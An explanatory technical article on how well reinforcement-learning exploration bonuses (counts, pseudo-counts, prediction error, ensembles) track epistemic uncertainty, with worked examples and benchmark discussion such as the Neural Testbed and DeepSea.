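# How well exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning track epistemic uncertainty

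## What is an exploration bonus, and what is it supposed to measure?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. All its data come from its own actions, so an agent that stays in one part of its environment learns little about the rest. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes this reliance on self-gathered data as often the limiting factor in whether an agent masters its environment.

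An exploration bonus is an extra reward, or intrinsic reward, that an agent gives itself for reaching situations it estimates to be unfamiliar. An agent cannot measure its own ignorance directly, so it computes the bonus from a proxy such as a visit count or a prediction error.

### A maze with one distant reward

In a simple example, an agent moves through a maze of ten junctions in a row, each with two doors. The correct door leads to the next junction, and the other ends the attempt, or episode. The correct door at the tenth junction gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. The correct door is on the left at some junctions and on the right at others, and the agent does not know which.

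Here the state is the junction where the agent stands, and an action is a choice of door. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less. The value function gives the expected return from each state, or from each state and action. If γ = 0.9 and the policy always takes the correct door, the value is 1 at the tenth junction, 0.9 at the ninth, and 0.9^9, or about 0.39, at the first.

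Before its first success, the agent has no such values. Every door it has tried has given zero reward, so it has no reason to prefer one and chooses at random. Its probability of getting through all ten junctions in an episode is (1/2)^10, so the first success takes 1,024 episodes on average, and each additional junction doubles that number. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses essentially this corridor to show that undirected exploration takes exponentially many episodes.

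*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a harder version, an N × N grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and reaches a chest in the far corner only by moving right every time. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb, and each move right reduces the reward by 0.01/N, so an agent that maximises the reward it currently expects avoids the chest. If the agent also takes occasional random actions, its expected learning time still grows as 2^N, which is about 10^15 episodes for N = 50. Yet practical algorithms that combine reinforcement learning with neural networks rely largely on randomly perturbing single actions, according to *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026).

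A bonus replaces the reward r with

r + λb

where b is the bonus and λ its weight. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, use this form with a novelty score between 0 and 1 as b. To see what it does in the maze, let b be 1 for a door the agent has never tried and 0 for any other, and let the agent recompute its values after each episode. A door that drops the agent out is worth nothing after one try. A door that leads on is worth something even though it has paid no reward, because untried doors lie beyond it and the value function carries their bonus back to the start. The agent therefore never takes the same dead door twice while the reward is still unfound. There are ten dead doors, so it finds the reward by the eleventh episode at the latest.

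The saving depends on the agent looking more than one step ahead. In the chest example, an agent that considers only what it will learn from its next step stops moving right once it has learned what the two actions do in the first cell.

A bonus also changes the task. Once the agent has tried all twenty doors, b is zero everywhere and the values are those of the original maze. But if a fault kept b at 1 for the dead door at the first junction, then with λ = 1 that door would be worth 1 in every episode, against 0.39 for the route to the reward, and the agent would always choose the dead door. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) therefore requires a bonus to fade to zero as the agent comes to understand its surroundings.

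Two methods limit the harm a bonus can do, though both still need a sound measure of what the agent does not know. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, prove that a bonus of the form γφ(h′) − φ(h) cannot lead the agent to a final policy that is worse at the real task, provided φ is a bounded score of the agent's history h that never falls as the history grows to h′. An ordinary bonus does not have this guarantee. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, object to simply adding the bonus b to the reward r because the estimate of r is unreliable early in learning. They instead use a weighted average, (1 − P)r + Pb, in which P rises with the agent's uncertainty.

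### The die and the sealed box

In the maze, trying a door once revealed everything about it. In most environments, one try is not enough because the same action can have different outcomes.

Suppose an agent must predict the next roll of a die it knows to be fair and the number of coins in a sealed box. The box holds between one and six coins, and as far as the agent can tell, each number is equally likely. The agent therefore assigns each number a probability of one sixth in both cases. Its uncertainty about the roll is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the environment, and seeing more rolls would not reduce it. The uncertainty about the box is epistemic because it comes from a lack of data, and the agent could remove it by looking inside.

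*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) draws the same contrast between a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. It also points out that a single forecast cannot express the difference, since a 50% chance of heads may reflect either a coin known to be fair or complete ignorance of the coin's bias.

Telling the two apart takes a spread of beliefs about how the world might be. Let θ stand for one possible description of the environment, and let the agent hold a posterior over θ, meaning the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would hold after seeing the data. For any outcome Y, the law of total variance then gives

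Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ])

The first term is the variance of the average outcome across possible worlds. The second is the variance within each world, averaged over worlds. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) identifies the first term with epistemic uncertainty and the second with aleatoric uncertainty. The total variance is 35/12, or about 2.92, for both the die and the box, but it is all aleatoric for the die and all epistemic for the box.

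The flip of a coin with unknown bias has both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and every bias is equally likely at first, the total variance of the first flip is 1/4, of which 1/12 is epistemic and 1/6 is aleatoric. After 98 flips, half of them heads, the epistemic part has fallen to about 0.0025, but the total is still 1/4. A bonus computed from the total variance would therefore be as large for the 99th flip as for the first.

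The same split works with entropy in place of variance. The epistemic term is then the mutual information between Y and θ, which is a natural target for a bonus because it equals how much seeing Y should, on average, reduce the agent's uncertainty about θ.

Epistemic uncertainty depends on how hard the system's behaviour is to learn as well as on how much data there is. Depeweg and colleagues fitted a model to 7,500 random moves in "wet chicken", a noisy test system in which an agent moves around a square. Data were scarcest in the bottom right corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in the top right. Crossing the top edge sends the agent back to the bottom, whereas at the bottom edge it only bounces, so the behaviour near the top takes more data to learn.

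Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that would shrink with more data, but this definition doesn't specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two inputs. At input 0 the labels are fair coin flips, and at input 1 the label equals a hidden bit. No amount of data from input 0 reduces the uncertainty about input 1, but one observation at input 1 removes it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends partly on how the data are collected. This is awkward for a learner that must accept whatever data arrive, but an exploring agent can go to input 1, and the bonus is meant to send it there.

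The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap when a learner sees one measurement may separate when it sees two, so what looked like randomness was missing information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues from such problems that the two terms are overloaded and cause confusion. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) takes the milder position that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. In exploration, that resource is more steps in the same environment, with the same sensors, wherever the agent can reach, and uncertainty is epistemic if such steps could remove it.

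### Next state, reward or value

An exploration bonus may be meant to measure an agent's uncertainty about where an action leads, what reward it gives, or how much long-run return will follow. Ma and Lee compute separate epistemic terms for transitions and rewards, then combine them. Caron and colleagues note that some earlier work with learned models covers only uncertainty about the dynamics.

The chest example shows that a bonus for uncertain transitions can miss uncertainty about reward. Once the agent has reached the last cell and moved left, it knows what both actions do there and can predict every next state along the route. The bonus has dropped to zero, but the agent still doesn't know whether the chest holds treasure or a bomb. Such a bonus can also reward learning that has no effect on value. Suppose a door opens at random onto one of two rooms, with odds the agent hasn't yet learned,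 and both rooms lead to the same exit for the same reward. The agent is uncertain about the next state, but nothing it could learn there would change the value of the door.

The best action is the one with the highest optimal value, so Diaz-Bone and colleagues aim their method at uncertainty about that value. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) also treats uncertainty about the value function as more fundamental than a visit count, and builds up that uncertainty from uncertainty about mean rewards and transition probabilities at each step. *Look Before Leap* (2025) separates methods that add a bonus to the reward from methods that model a posterior over the value function.

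An agent can be uncertain about things that are not worth finding out. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the gain in the best achievable expected return that comes from what the agent has seen. Watching television may supply plenty of new information with no such value. Searching an empty section of a maze earns no immediate reward but has positive value because it narrows the remaining search. A perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would therefore be an imperfect guide to where to go, though a much better one than a measure that responds to noise.

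### Four stand-ins for ignorance

Four kinds of exploration bonus are common in the literature. Count-based bonuses shrink as the number of visits n to a state grows, commonly as 1/n or 1/√n, and use an estimated pseudo-count where exact counting is impossible. Random network distillation (RND) uses the error of a network trained to copy a fixed, randomly initialised one. Prediction-error bonuses grow with the error in predicting what happens next. Ensemble disagreement is the variance among the predictions of several networks trained on the same task. *CIG* (2026) groups prediction error, disagreement and density estimates (the basis of many pseudo-counts) as rewards that score each transition against the agent's accumulated experience.

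None of these bonuses is the epistemic term itself. Disagreement is closest in form, with trained networks in place of possible worlds. The others need an argument that the bonus reflects what the agent doesn't know. Stadie and colleagues explicitly assume that where the agent's model predicts badly, the agent needs to learn more about that part of the environment. The die is a counterexample, because the agent predicts each roll badly but has nothing left to learn.

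*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an environment built around this gap. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after a delay the agent does not know, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine into one of two modes. In inspection mode, the agent immediately learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays dark. In play mode, the agent does not get this information, and the display keeps showing digits and colours that follow a probabilistic rule the agent already knows.

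The optimal policies were computed exactly, so poor training cannot explain the results. Under the pseudo-count bonus, every optimal policy skips the inspection over any horizon of 64 steps or more. A reward for surprising observations has the same effect at every discount below 1. The playing agent will notice the alarm if it rings, but it cannot learn from any finite period of silence whether the alarm will ring later. A reward for information gained about the alarm favours inspection at every discount below 1. The environment is artificial, and the result does not show how often such cases arise in practice, but it does show that better optimisation alone cannot be relied on to make a bonus match what there is to learn.

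Each of these signals should be large when the agent is ignorant and small when it is not. A large bonus for something the agent already knows wastes steps, but a small bonus for something it doesn't know may be worse, because the agent then has no reason to try an action that could lead to reward. The size of the bonus matters as well as how it ranks states, because the agent adds the bonus b to the reward r. A signal that only ranks states correctly can send the agent to the right places first, but if the bonus is ten times too large for the underlying uncertainty, it can keep the agent exploring long after it has learned enough to collect the reward.

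## How can anyone test whether a bonus is calibrated?

Epistemic uncertainty is the spread of a posterior, which depends on the agent's data and prior, so an experimenter cannot measure it from the environment alone. Nobody can compute that posterior for a neural network learning a video game. Anyone testing a bonus must therefore compare it with some other reference, and the result can depend on which reference they choose.

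### What to compare a bonus with

The simplest test compares the bonus with true visit counts. In a small world, an experimenter can record how often the agent has visited each state without showing it the counts. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a 42 × 42 grid that the agent saw only as 84 × 84-pixel images. After 100,000 steps, they plotted each method's bonus against 1/√N, where N is the true number of visits. One pseudo-count method gave the same bonus after 1 visit as after 25, although 1/√N falls by a factor of five over that range.

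The reference is 1/√N because the typical error of an average of N noisy observations shrinks at that rate. In a deterministic world, one visit can reveal everything, and Lobel and colleagues accept that 1/√N may be inappropriate there. A count also leaves out whatever the agent can infer about one state from others. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives an example in which the reward is a linear function of an action's features. A bonus based on how densely the agent had sampled those features did not track the agent's uncertainty about the reward.

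In a few models, the exact posterior is available. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the function can change. If the agent has made one observation, at x₁, with noise of variance s², the posterior variance at x is

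k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²)

With ℓ = 1 and s = 0.1, the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before the observation. Afterwards it is about 0.10 at x₁, 0.80 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3. An experimenter can compare these numbers with a network's uncertainty. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used the exact posterior as a reference in this way. They drew a random function from a Gaussian process and gave each method 150 noisy observations in three tight clusters, to test whether its uncertainty grew in the gaps between them.

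This posterior is exact only for an agent that starts with the right kernel. The value function of a real task does not come from a known Gaussian process, so a method can pass here and still fail on images. Failure is more informative, because a method that is wrong in such an easy case gives little reason to trust it in a harder one. For this reason, Osband and colleagues use Gaussian linear models as a sanity check. They also describe a check that needs no posterior. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, and some researchers treat the resulting variation in predictions as epistemic uncertainty. That variation stays the same if every observation in the training data appears a thousand times instead of once, even though a thousand real repetitions should make an agent much less uncertain.

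Another option is to compare the bonus with the agent's error, but the error is only one of the possible outcomes that make up the agent's uncertainty. An agent that guesses that the sealed box holds four coins may happen to be right, in which case its error is zero but it is just as uncertain as before. With real data, the gap between a prediction and a noisy label also includes aleatoric noise. To avoid this, Diaz-Bone and colleagues treated the predictions of a network trained on the full dataset as the truth, but that network has errors of its own.

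An experimenter can estimate the true value of a state under a policy by running the policy from that state many times and averaging the returns, which are called Monte Carlo returns. Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart, chose 120 starting states, and averaged 16 runs from each. The method requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and 16 runs still leave some noise if the policy or the environment is random. It also estimates the value of the frozen policy, whereas an exploring agent needs to know about the value of the best policy.

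The remaining reference to compare a bonus against is the agent's success in later decisions. This is closest to what a bonus is for, but it also depends on how the agent plans, what network it uses and how the experimenter tuned it.

### Order and size

Researchers can score a bonus in several ways once they have a reference. A common one is the correlation between the bonus and the absolute error, which is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line. Multiplying every bonus by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether the bonuses are the right size.

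Even a perfect bonus does not correlate perfectly with the absolute errors, because each error is a random draw. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 in half the states and 3 in the other half, and the bonus equals the correct standard deviation. Its correlation with the absolute errors is only about 0.51. A reported correlation of 0.3 may therefore be less bad than it looks, although the highest possible correlation differs from task to task.

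AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a larger bonus than a randomly chosen familiar one. It depends only on the order of the bonuses, and someone has to decide which inputs count as unfamiliar. In the cart-and-pole test, Diaz-Bone and colleagues estimated how densely the policy visited each part of the state space. They called the densest third of their test states familiar and the sparsest third unfamiliar, and left out the middle third.

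Coverage is the share of cases in which the truth lies within a stated distance of the prediction. With a calibrated Gaussian posterior, the truth should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. Coverage tests whether the stated uncertainty is the right size, but very wide intervals always give high coverage, so the figure means little unless the interval width is reported with it.

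Lobel and colleagues also computed the mean squared difference between the bonus and 1/√N over all the states the agent had visited. This tests both how the bonus ranks states and how large it is. A signal with no natural unit, such as the error of random network distillation, can therefore score badly because of its scale alone. For example, a bonus of 5/√N would score badly, although dividing its weight λ by five would correct the error.

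These measures can rank the same methods differently. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared two kinds of ensemble on eight standard regression datasets, holding out the middle third of one input's range as unfamiliar. An ensemble with random prior functions of short length scale was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs with large errors, with a mean AUROC of 0.844 against 0.734 for an ensemble trained on resampled data without priors. But it was worse at predicting the size of its errors, with a mean correlation of 0.176 against 0.304.

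The order of the bonuses and their size affect the agent's next choice differently. Suppose an agent chooses among four slot machines and underestimates the value of each, with errors of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Bonus A is a tenth of each machine's error, and bonus B is 1 for every machine.

| Machine | True average | Estimate | Error | Estimate + A | Estimate + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
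| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.5 |

Bonus A has a correlation of 1 with the error but covers none of the errors. Bonus B covers all of them, but it is the same for every machine, so it can't rank them and its correlation with the error is undefined. If machines 1 and 2 count as unfamiliar, the AUROC is 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

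An agent that plays the machine with the highest sum chooses machine 4 under either bonus, as it would with no bonus, even though machine 1 pays 0.2 more per play. If the bonus equaled the error, each sum would equal the machine's true average, and the agent would choose machine 1.

Setting λ = 10 fully corrects bonus A, but no value of λ corrects bonus B, which is a reason to care about ranking first. However, finding the right λ requires knowing the errors, and the agent doesn't know them. A single λ also works only if the ratio of bonus to error is the same in every state and throughout training.

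### Too small and too large

Many exploration algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on optimism. The agent adds a bonus to each estimated value so that, with high probability, the sum is at least the true optimal value, and then takes the action with the highest sum. If the sum is too high, the agent tends to try the action, get data and correct the estimate. If it is too low, the agent may never try the action again and so never correct the estimate, as happens with machine 1 under bonus A.

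*A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) derives the bonus from a set of models of the environment that are plausible given the agent's data. The paper proves that planning as if the most favourable of these models were true is equivalent to planning with the estimated model and adding a bonus at each step. The size of the bonus depends on how wide the set is. If the set contains the true model, the optimistic value V⁺ of the starting state is at least the true optimal value V*.

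The cost of exploring is the regret, the gap between V* and the value V^π of the policy the agent actually follows. Since V⁺ is at least V*,

V* − V^π ≤ V⁺ − V^π

The right-hand side compares a policy's value in the agent's favourable model with its value in the real world. These values differ only because of the bonuses and the errors in the estimated model, and the bonuses are large enough to bound those errors. Neu and Pike-Burke conclude that total regret is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, plus a term for chance. Using a larger bonus preserves the guarantee but weakens the bound.

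The bonuses must shrink as visits accumulate, as well as cover the errors. Over 10,000 visits to a state, a constant bonus of 1 adds up to 10,000, while a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit adds up to about 199. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) identifies the sum of all bonuses as the leading contributor to its regret bound.

Bonuses that come with a proof can be very large. In *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main term of the bonus after n visits, leaving aside corrections for inexact counts, is

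(H + 1) √( ln(8SAHT/δ) / 2n )

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The optimistic values then hold with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Take H = 10, S = 100, A = 2, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. After one visit, the bonus is about 34, although with rewards between 0 and 1 no episode can return more than 10. It takes 12 visits to bring the bonus below 10 and more than 1,100 to bring it below 1.

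The bonus is this large because it must bound the error for every state, action and episode at once. It far exceeds the typical error, so it is safe without being calibrated. A practical agent with a smaller, tuned λ may learn faster, but the proof no longer applies, and it matters much more whether the bonus is larger where the error is larger.

### Ten boxes, one bit or ten

The measures so far score uncertainty one state at a time. This misses how uncertainty in one state relates to uncertainty in another.

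Suppose an agent can enter either of two rooms, each with ten sealed boxes. Each box has a 1/2 probability of holding a coin. In the first room, either all ten boxes hold a coin or none does. In the second, the contents of each box are independent of the others. Taken individually, the boxes are equally uncertain, each with a variance of 1/4, all of it epistemic. But opening one box reveals the contents of all ten in the first room and only that box's contents in the second.

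A marginal prediction is about one box, and a joint prediction is about several boxes together. The two rooms have the same marginal predictions but different joint predictions. The probability that all ten boxes hold a coin is 1/2 in the first room and 1/1,024 in the second.

If the bonus for each box equals its variance, the bonuses in each room total 2.5. After the agent opens one box and updates its beliefs correctly, the total falls to 0 in the first room and 2.25 in the second, so the agent will not waste time on the other nine boxes in the first room. But the bonus gave it no reason to go to that room first, even though opening one box there teaches it the most. A count-based bonus does worse because it still rewards the agent for opening the other nine boxes in the first room, whose counts are zero even though the agent already knows what is in them.

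*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent loses reward because it has only marginal predictions. In this bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among K actions with unknown average rewards, and there are no states to move between. The agent knows that K − 1 of the actions give 1 or 0 with equal probability on each try. The last action either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the two cases are equally likely. The marginal probability of a 1 is 50% for every action, so an agent with only marginal predictions, even perfect ones, cannot tell the last action from the others and needs a number of tries proportional to K to find the best policy. An agent with joint predictions can tell them apart at once, because the probability of two 1s in a row is 1/2 for the last action and 1/4 for any other.

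Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions are enough for efficient exploration in bandits. Their agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, which means that it draws one possible world from its beliefs and takes the action that is best in that world. Thompson sampling has no explicit bonus, but it depends on the same spread of beliefs. They measure prediction error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the correct probability and the predicted one. If the agent predicts τ rounds of outcomes for all the actions jointly with an error of at most ε, its regret over T steps is at most

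√(½ K T log K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T

The first term is the usual bound for exact Thompson sampling, and it grows more slowly than T. The term with ε accounts for inaccurate joint predictions. The term with τ accounts for looking only a limited number of rounds ahead, and it can be large. With ten actions, reducing it to 0.1 per step requires joint predictions over 5,000 rounds. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about agents that do well on short joint predictions.

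Researchers have disagreed about whether joint scores add anything in practice. According to Wen and colleagues, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2021) held that marginal scores almost entirely determine joint ones. The bandit example shows that this isn't always true, but it doesn't show how often real networks with similar marginal scores have different joint scores.

### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark to measure this. Each problem starts with a random neural network, with two hidden layers of 50 units, that takes two numbers as input and outputs the probabilities of two labels. The benchmark draws inputs from a Gaussian, draws labels according to the network's probabilities, and gives an agent between 1 and 1,000 labelled examples. Three temperature settings control how random the labels are. "Agent" here means a method of learning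 and prediction, because this part of the benchmark involves no exploration.

After training, the agent predicts either one label or ten labels jointly. Because the benchmark created the random network, it can compute the true probability of the labels exactly. The loss is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the agent's probability. It estimates the KL divergence, and lower is better. The table gives this loss for one and ten labels, along with the expected calibration error, the usual measure of the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

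| Agent | Calibration error | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Bayes by Backprop learns a probability distribution for each weight of a network. A hypermodel is a network that generates the weights of other networks. Langevin sampling adds noise to training so that the weights it visits are approximate samples from the posterior. With unlimited computation, it should recover the exact posterior.

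The agents perform almost equally well on single labels, with accuracy between 79.0% and 79.6%. When they predict ten labels jointly, the ensemble with prior functions has a loss 26% below the single network's, and Langevin sampling has a loss 31% below it. A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss should be about ten times its marginal loss, and it roughly is. The plain ensemble does hardly any better than the single network, which suggests that its members do not differ in the right way. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same pattern on the testbed, where marginal scores are similar after tuning but joint scores differ clearly.

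The calibration error is also slightly higher for the three agents with the best joint scores. It measures whether an agent's overall probabilities match the observed frequencies, which can happen even if the agent doesn't separate what it doesn't know from what is random. A low calibration error is therefore not evidence that an exploration bonus is calibrated.

Osband and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict how well agents make decisions. They turned the random networks into bandit problems with up to 50 input dimensions and 1,000 actions, and ran each agent with Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps. Langevin sampling was too slow to include. Regret was highly correlated with the joint loss on ten labels, but not significantly with the marginal loss on one. The finding held for 2, 10 and 50 dimensions. When they varied the width and activation function of the random networks,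 agents' joint scores and regret stayed highly correlated from one setting to another, whereas their marginal scores sometimes reversed.

This is good evidence that marginal scores can miss what matters for exploration, but weaker evidence that joint scores capture it. The bandit comparison covers six kinds of agent, and only two of them, both with prior functions, had clearly better joint scores. Something else about prior functions could therefore produce the same correlation. The ensemble also had an advantage it would not have in a real task, because its prior functions came from the same random process that generated the problems.

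The scores also don't show how far any agent is from the correct uncertainty. They compare each agent with the true labelling network, which no agent could identify from limited data, so even exact Bayesian reasoning would have a loss above zero. Osband and colleagues could not compute this minimum loss. The theorem from Wen and colleagues doesn't help here, because with 1,000 actions and ten rounds its bound on the loss per step is above 200, while the largest possible loss is 1.

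*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) and Osband and colleagues both describe the testbed as a sanity check made of small, artificial tasks. A poor score is a warning about a method, but a good score doesn't show how the method will behave with images, or when rewards come many steps after the actions that led to them.

### DeepSea

Actions in a bandit problem have no long-term consequences, so bandits cannot test whether an agent will pass through familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a task for this called DeepSea. It is the N × N grid with a chest in the far corner, except that the chest always holds treasure, worth a reward of 1.

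The agent must still move right at every step, and it receives a small penalty each time. Which of the two actions moves it right varies at random from cell to cell but stays the same for each cell throughout, so the agent cannot succeed by repeating one action.

The suite runs each agent for 10,000 episodes on grids from N = 10 to N = 50. The score is the share of runs in which the average regret falls below 0.9 in fewer than 2^N episodes, the expected time for random actions. In 10,000 episodes, a random agent would find the treasure about ten times at N = 10, but would have only about a 1% chance of finding it at all at N = 20. The larger grids therefore provide most of the evidence. Of three baseline agents, only one, which was designed for exploration, scaled well to them.

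Researchers use DeepSea in several forms. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) reports the suite's exploration score, which combines 62 variations of DeepSea, a version with random transitions, and a cart-and-pole task. Diaz-Bone and colleagues remove the reward and measure what share of a 50 × 50 grid the agent visits in 500,000 steps. They call this share coverage, but it doesn't measure whether intervals contain the true value.

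DeepSea is a demanding test of whether distant novelty influences the agent's current actions, but a much weaker test of calibration. The penalties for moving right all the way total only 0.01, so a bonus a tenth of the proper size can still draw the agent to the corner. An oversized bonus can also pass, because an agent meets the regret threshold if it reaches the treasure in roughly one episode in ten.

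The standard version of DeepSea also gives every cell its own input, so no cell resembles any other. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that this makes almost any random prior function a useful novelty signal. An agent that explores DeepSea well may still misjudge which states are familiar when it has to recognise them from images.

Osband and colleagues deliberately score only behaviour, which lets them compare agents with very different internals. But a failure then has several possible explanations. The bonus may be wrong, or the agent may fail to carry a good bonus back through 50 steps of value learning. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to look at the bonus itself, which is easy to compare with recorded visit counts in a grid this small.

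## Do count-based bonuses recover visit counts, and is a count a measure of uncertainty?

Lobel and colleagues measure accuracy against the true visit count. An agent that sees images has no list of states to count, so it has to estimate the count. Even a perfect count only records where the agent has been, which may differ from what it still doesn't know.

### Why the bonus falls with the square root

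Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that keeps a table. For each state s and action a, the table holds the number of visits n(s, a), the average reward R̂ and the observed frequency T̂ of each next state s′. The agent solves

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

where the sum runs over next states and the maximum over next actions. It then takes the action with the highest Q.

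The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its true mean. If each observation lies between 0 and 1, the average of n of them is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, that distance is 0.136 after 100 observations and 0.068 after 400, so halving the distance takes four times as many observations.

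A single bonus can cover uncertainty about both the reward and the next state, because the reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next state counts as one observation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this sum lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the interval widens by that factor. Strehl and Littman therefore use

β = (1/(1 − γ)) √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and m is the largest number of visits to each pair that the agent uses. The logarithm makes the bound hold for every pair and every visit number at once.

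With this β, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal on all but a limited number of steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on those exceptions is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). For 100 states, two actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 20 trillion steps. The theorem rules out an agent that stays wrong forever, but it gives almost no information about how fast a practical agent learns.

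According to *Curious Explorer* (2021), Kolter and Ng (2009) showed that no bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n can have a guarantee of this kind. They studied a Bayesian bonus proportional to 1/(1 + n), which shrinks faster than the typical error in an average. After 100 flips of a fair coin, the average is typically off by about 0.05, but 1/(1 + n) has already fallen to about 0.01. An agent that gets unlucky early results from an action may therefore underrate it and have too small a bonus to try it again.

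The same result applies to fully Bayesian agents, which is a problem for anyone who wants a bonus to equal posterior uncertainty. A Bayesian agent explores as much as is worthwhile under its prior, but the guarantee must also hold in environments that are very unlikely under that prior.

### From densities to counts

In a video game, the same image rarely appears twice, so a table of counts would contain almost nothing but zeros and ones. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace the table with a density model, which gives each possible state a probability based on the states seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of state x now, and ρ′ its probability after the model trains on x once more. If the model worked by counting, there would be a pseudo-count N̂ for x and a total n̂ such that

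ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Putting N̂ = ρn̂ into the second equation gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and so

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more observation raises the probability of x by a large proportion, x is new to the model and its pseudo-count is low.

We can check the formula on a model that counts visits but adds one to every count so that no state has probability zero. Suppose there are ten states and the agent has made 90 visits, four of them to x. Then ρ = 5/100 and ρ′ = 6/101, and the formula gives N̂ = 5, which is the true count plus the one that the model added. The formula gives N + 1 for any number of states and visits.

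Other density models have to meet several conditions, which Lobel and colleagues and Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, set out:

- The model's probabilities must sum to 1.
- Training on a state must never lower that state's probability, since the pseudo-count would then be negative.
- The model must train on each state exactly once, in the order in which the agent meets them.
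- The effect of one more observation must shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of steps so far.

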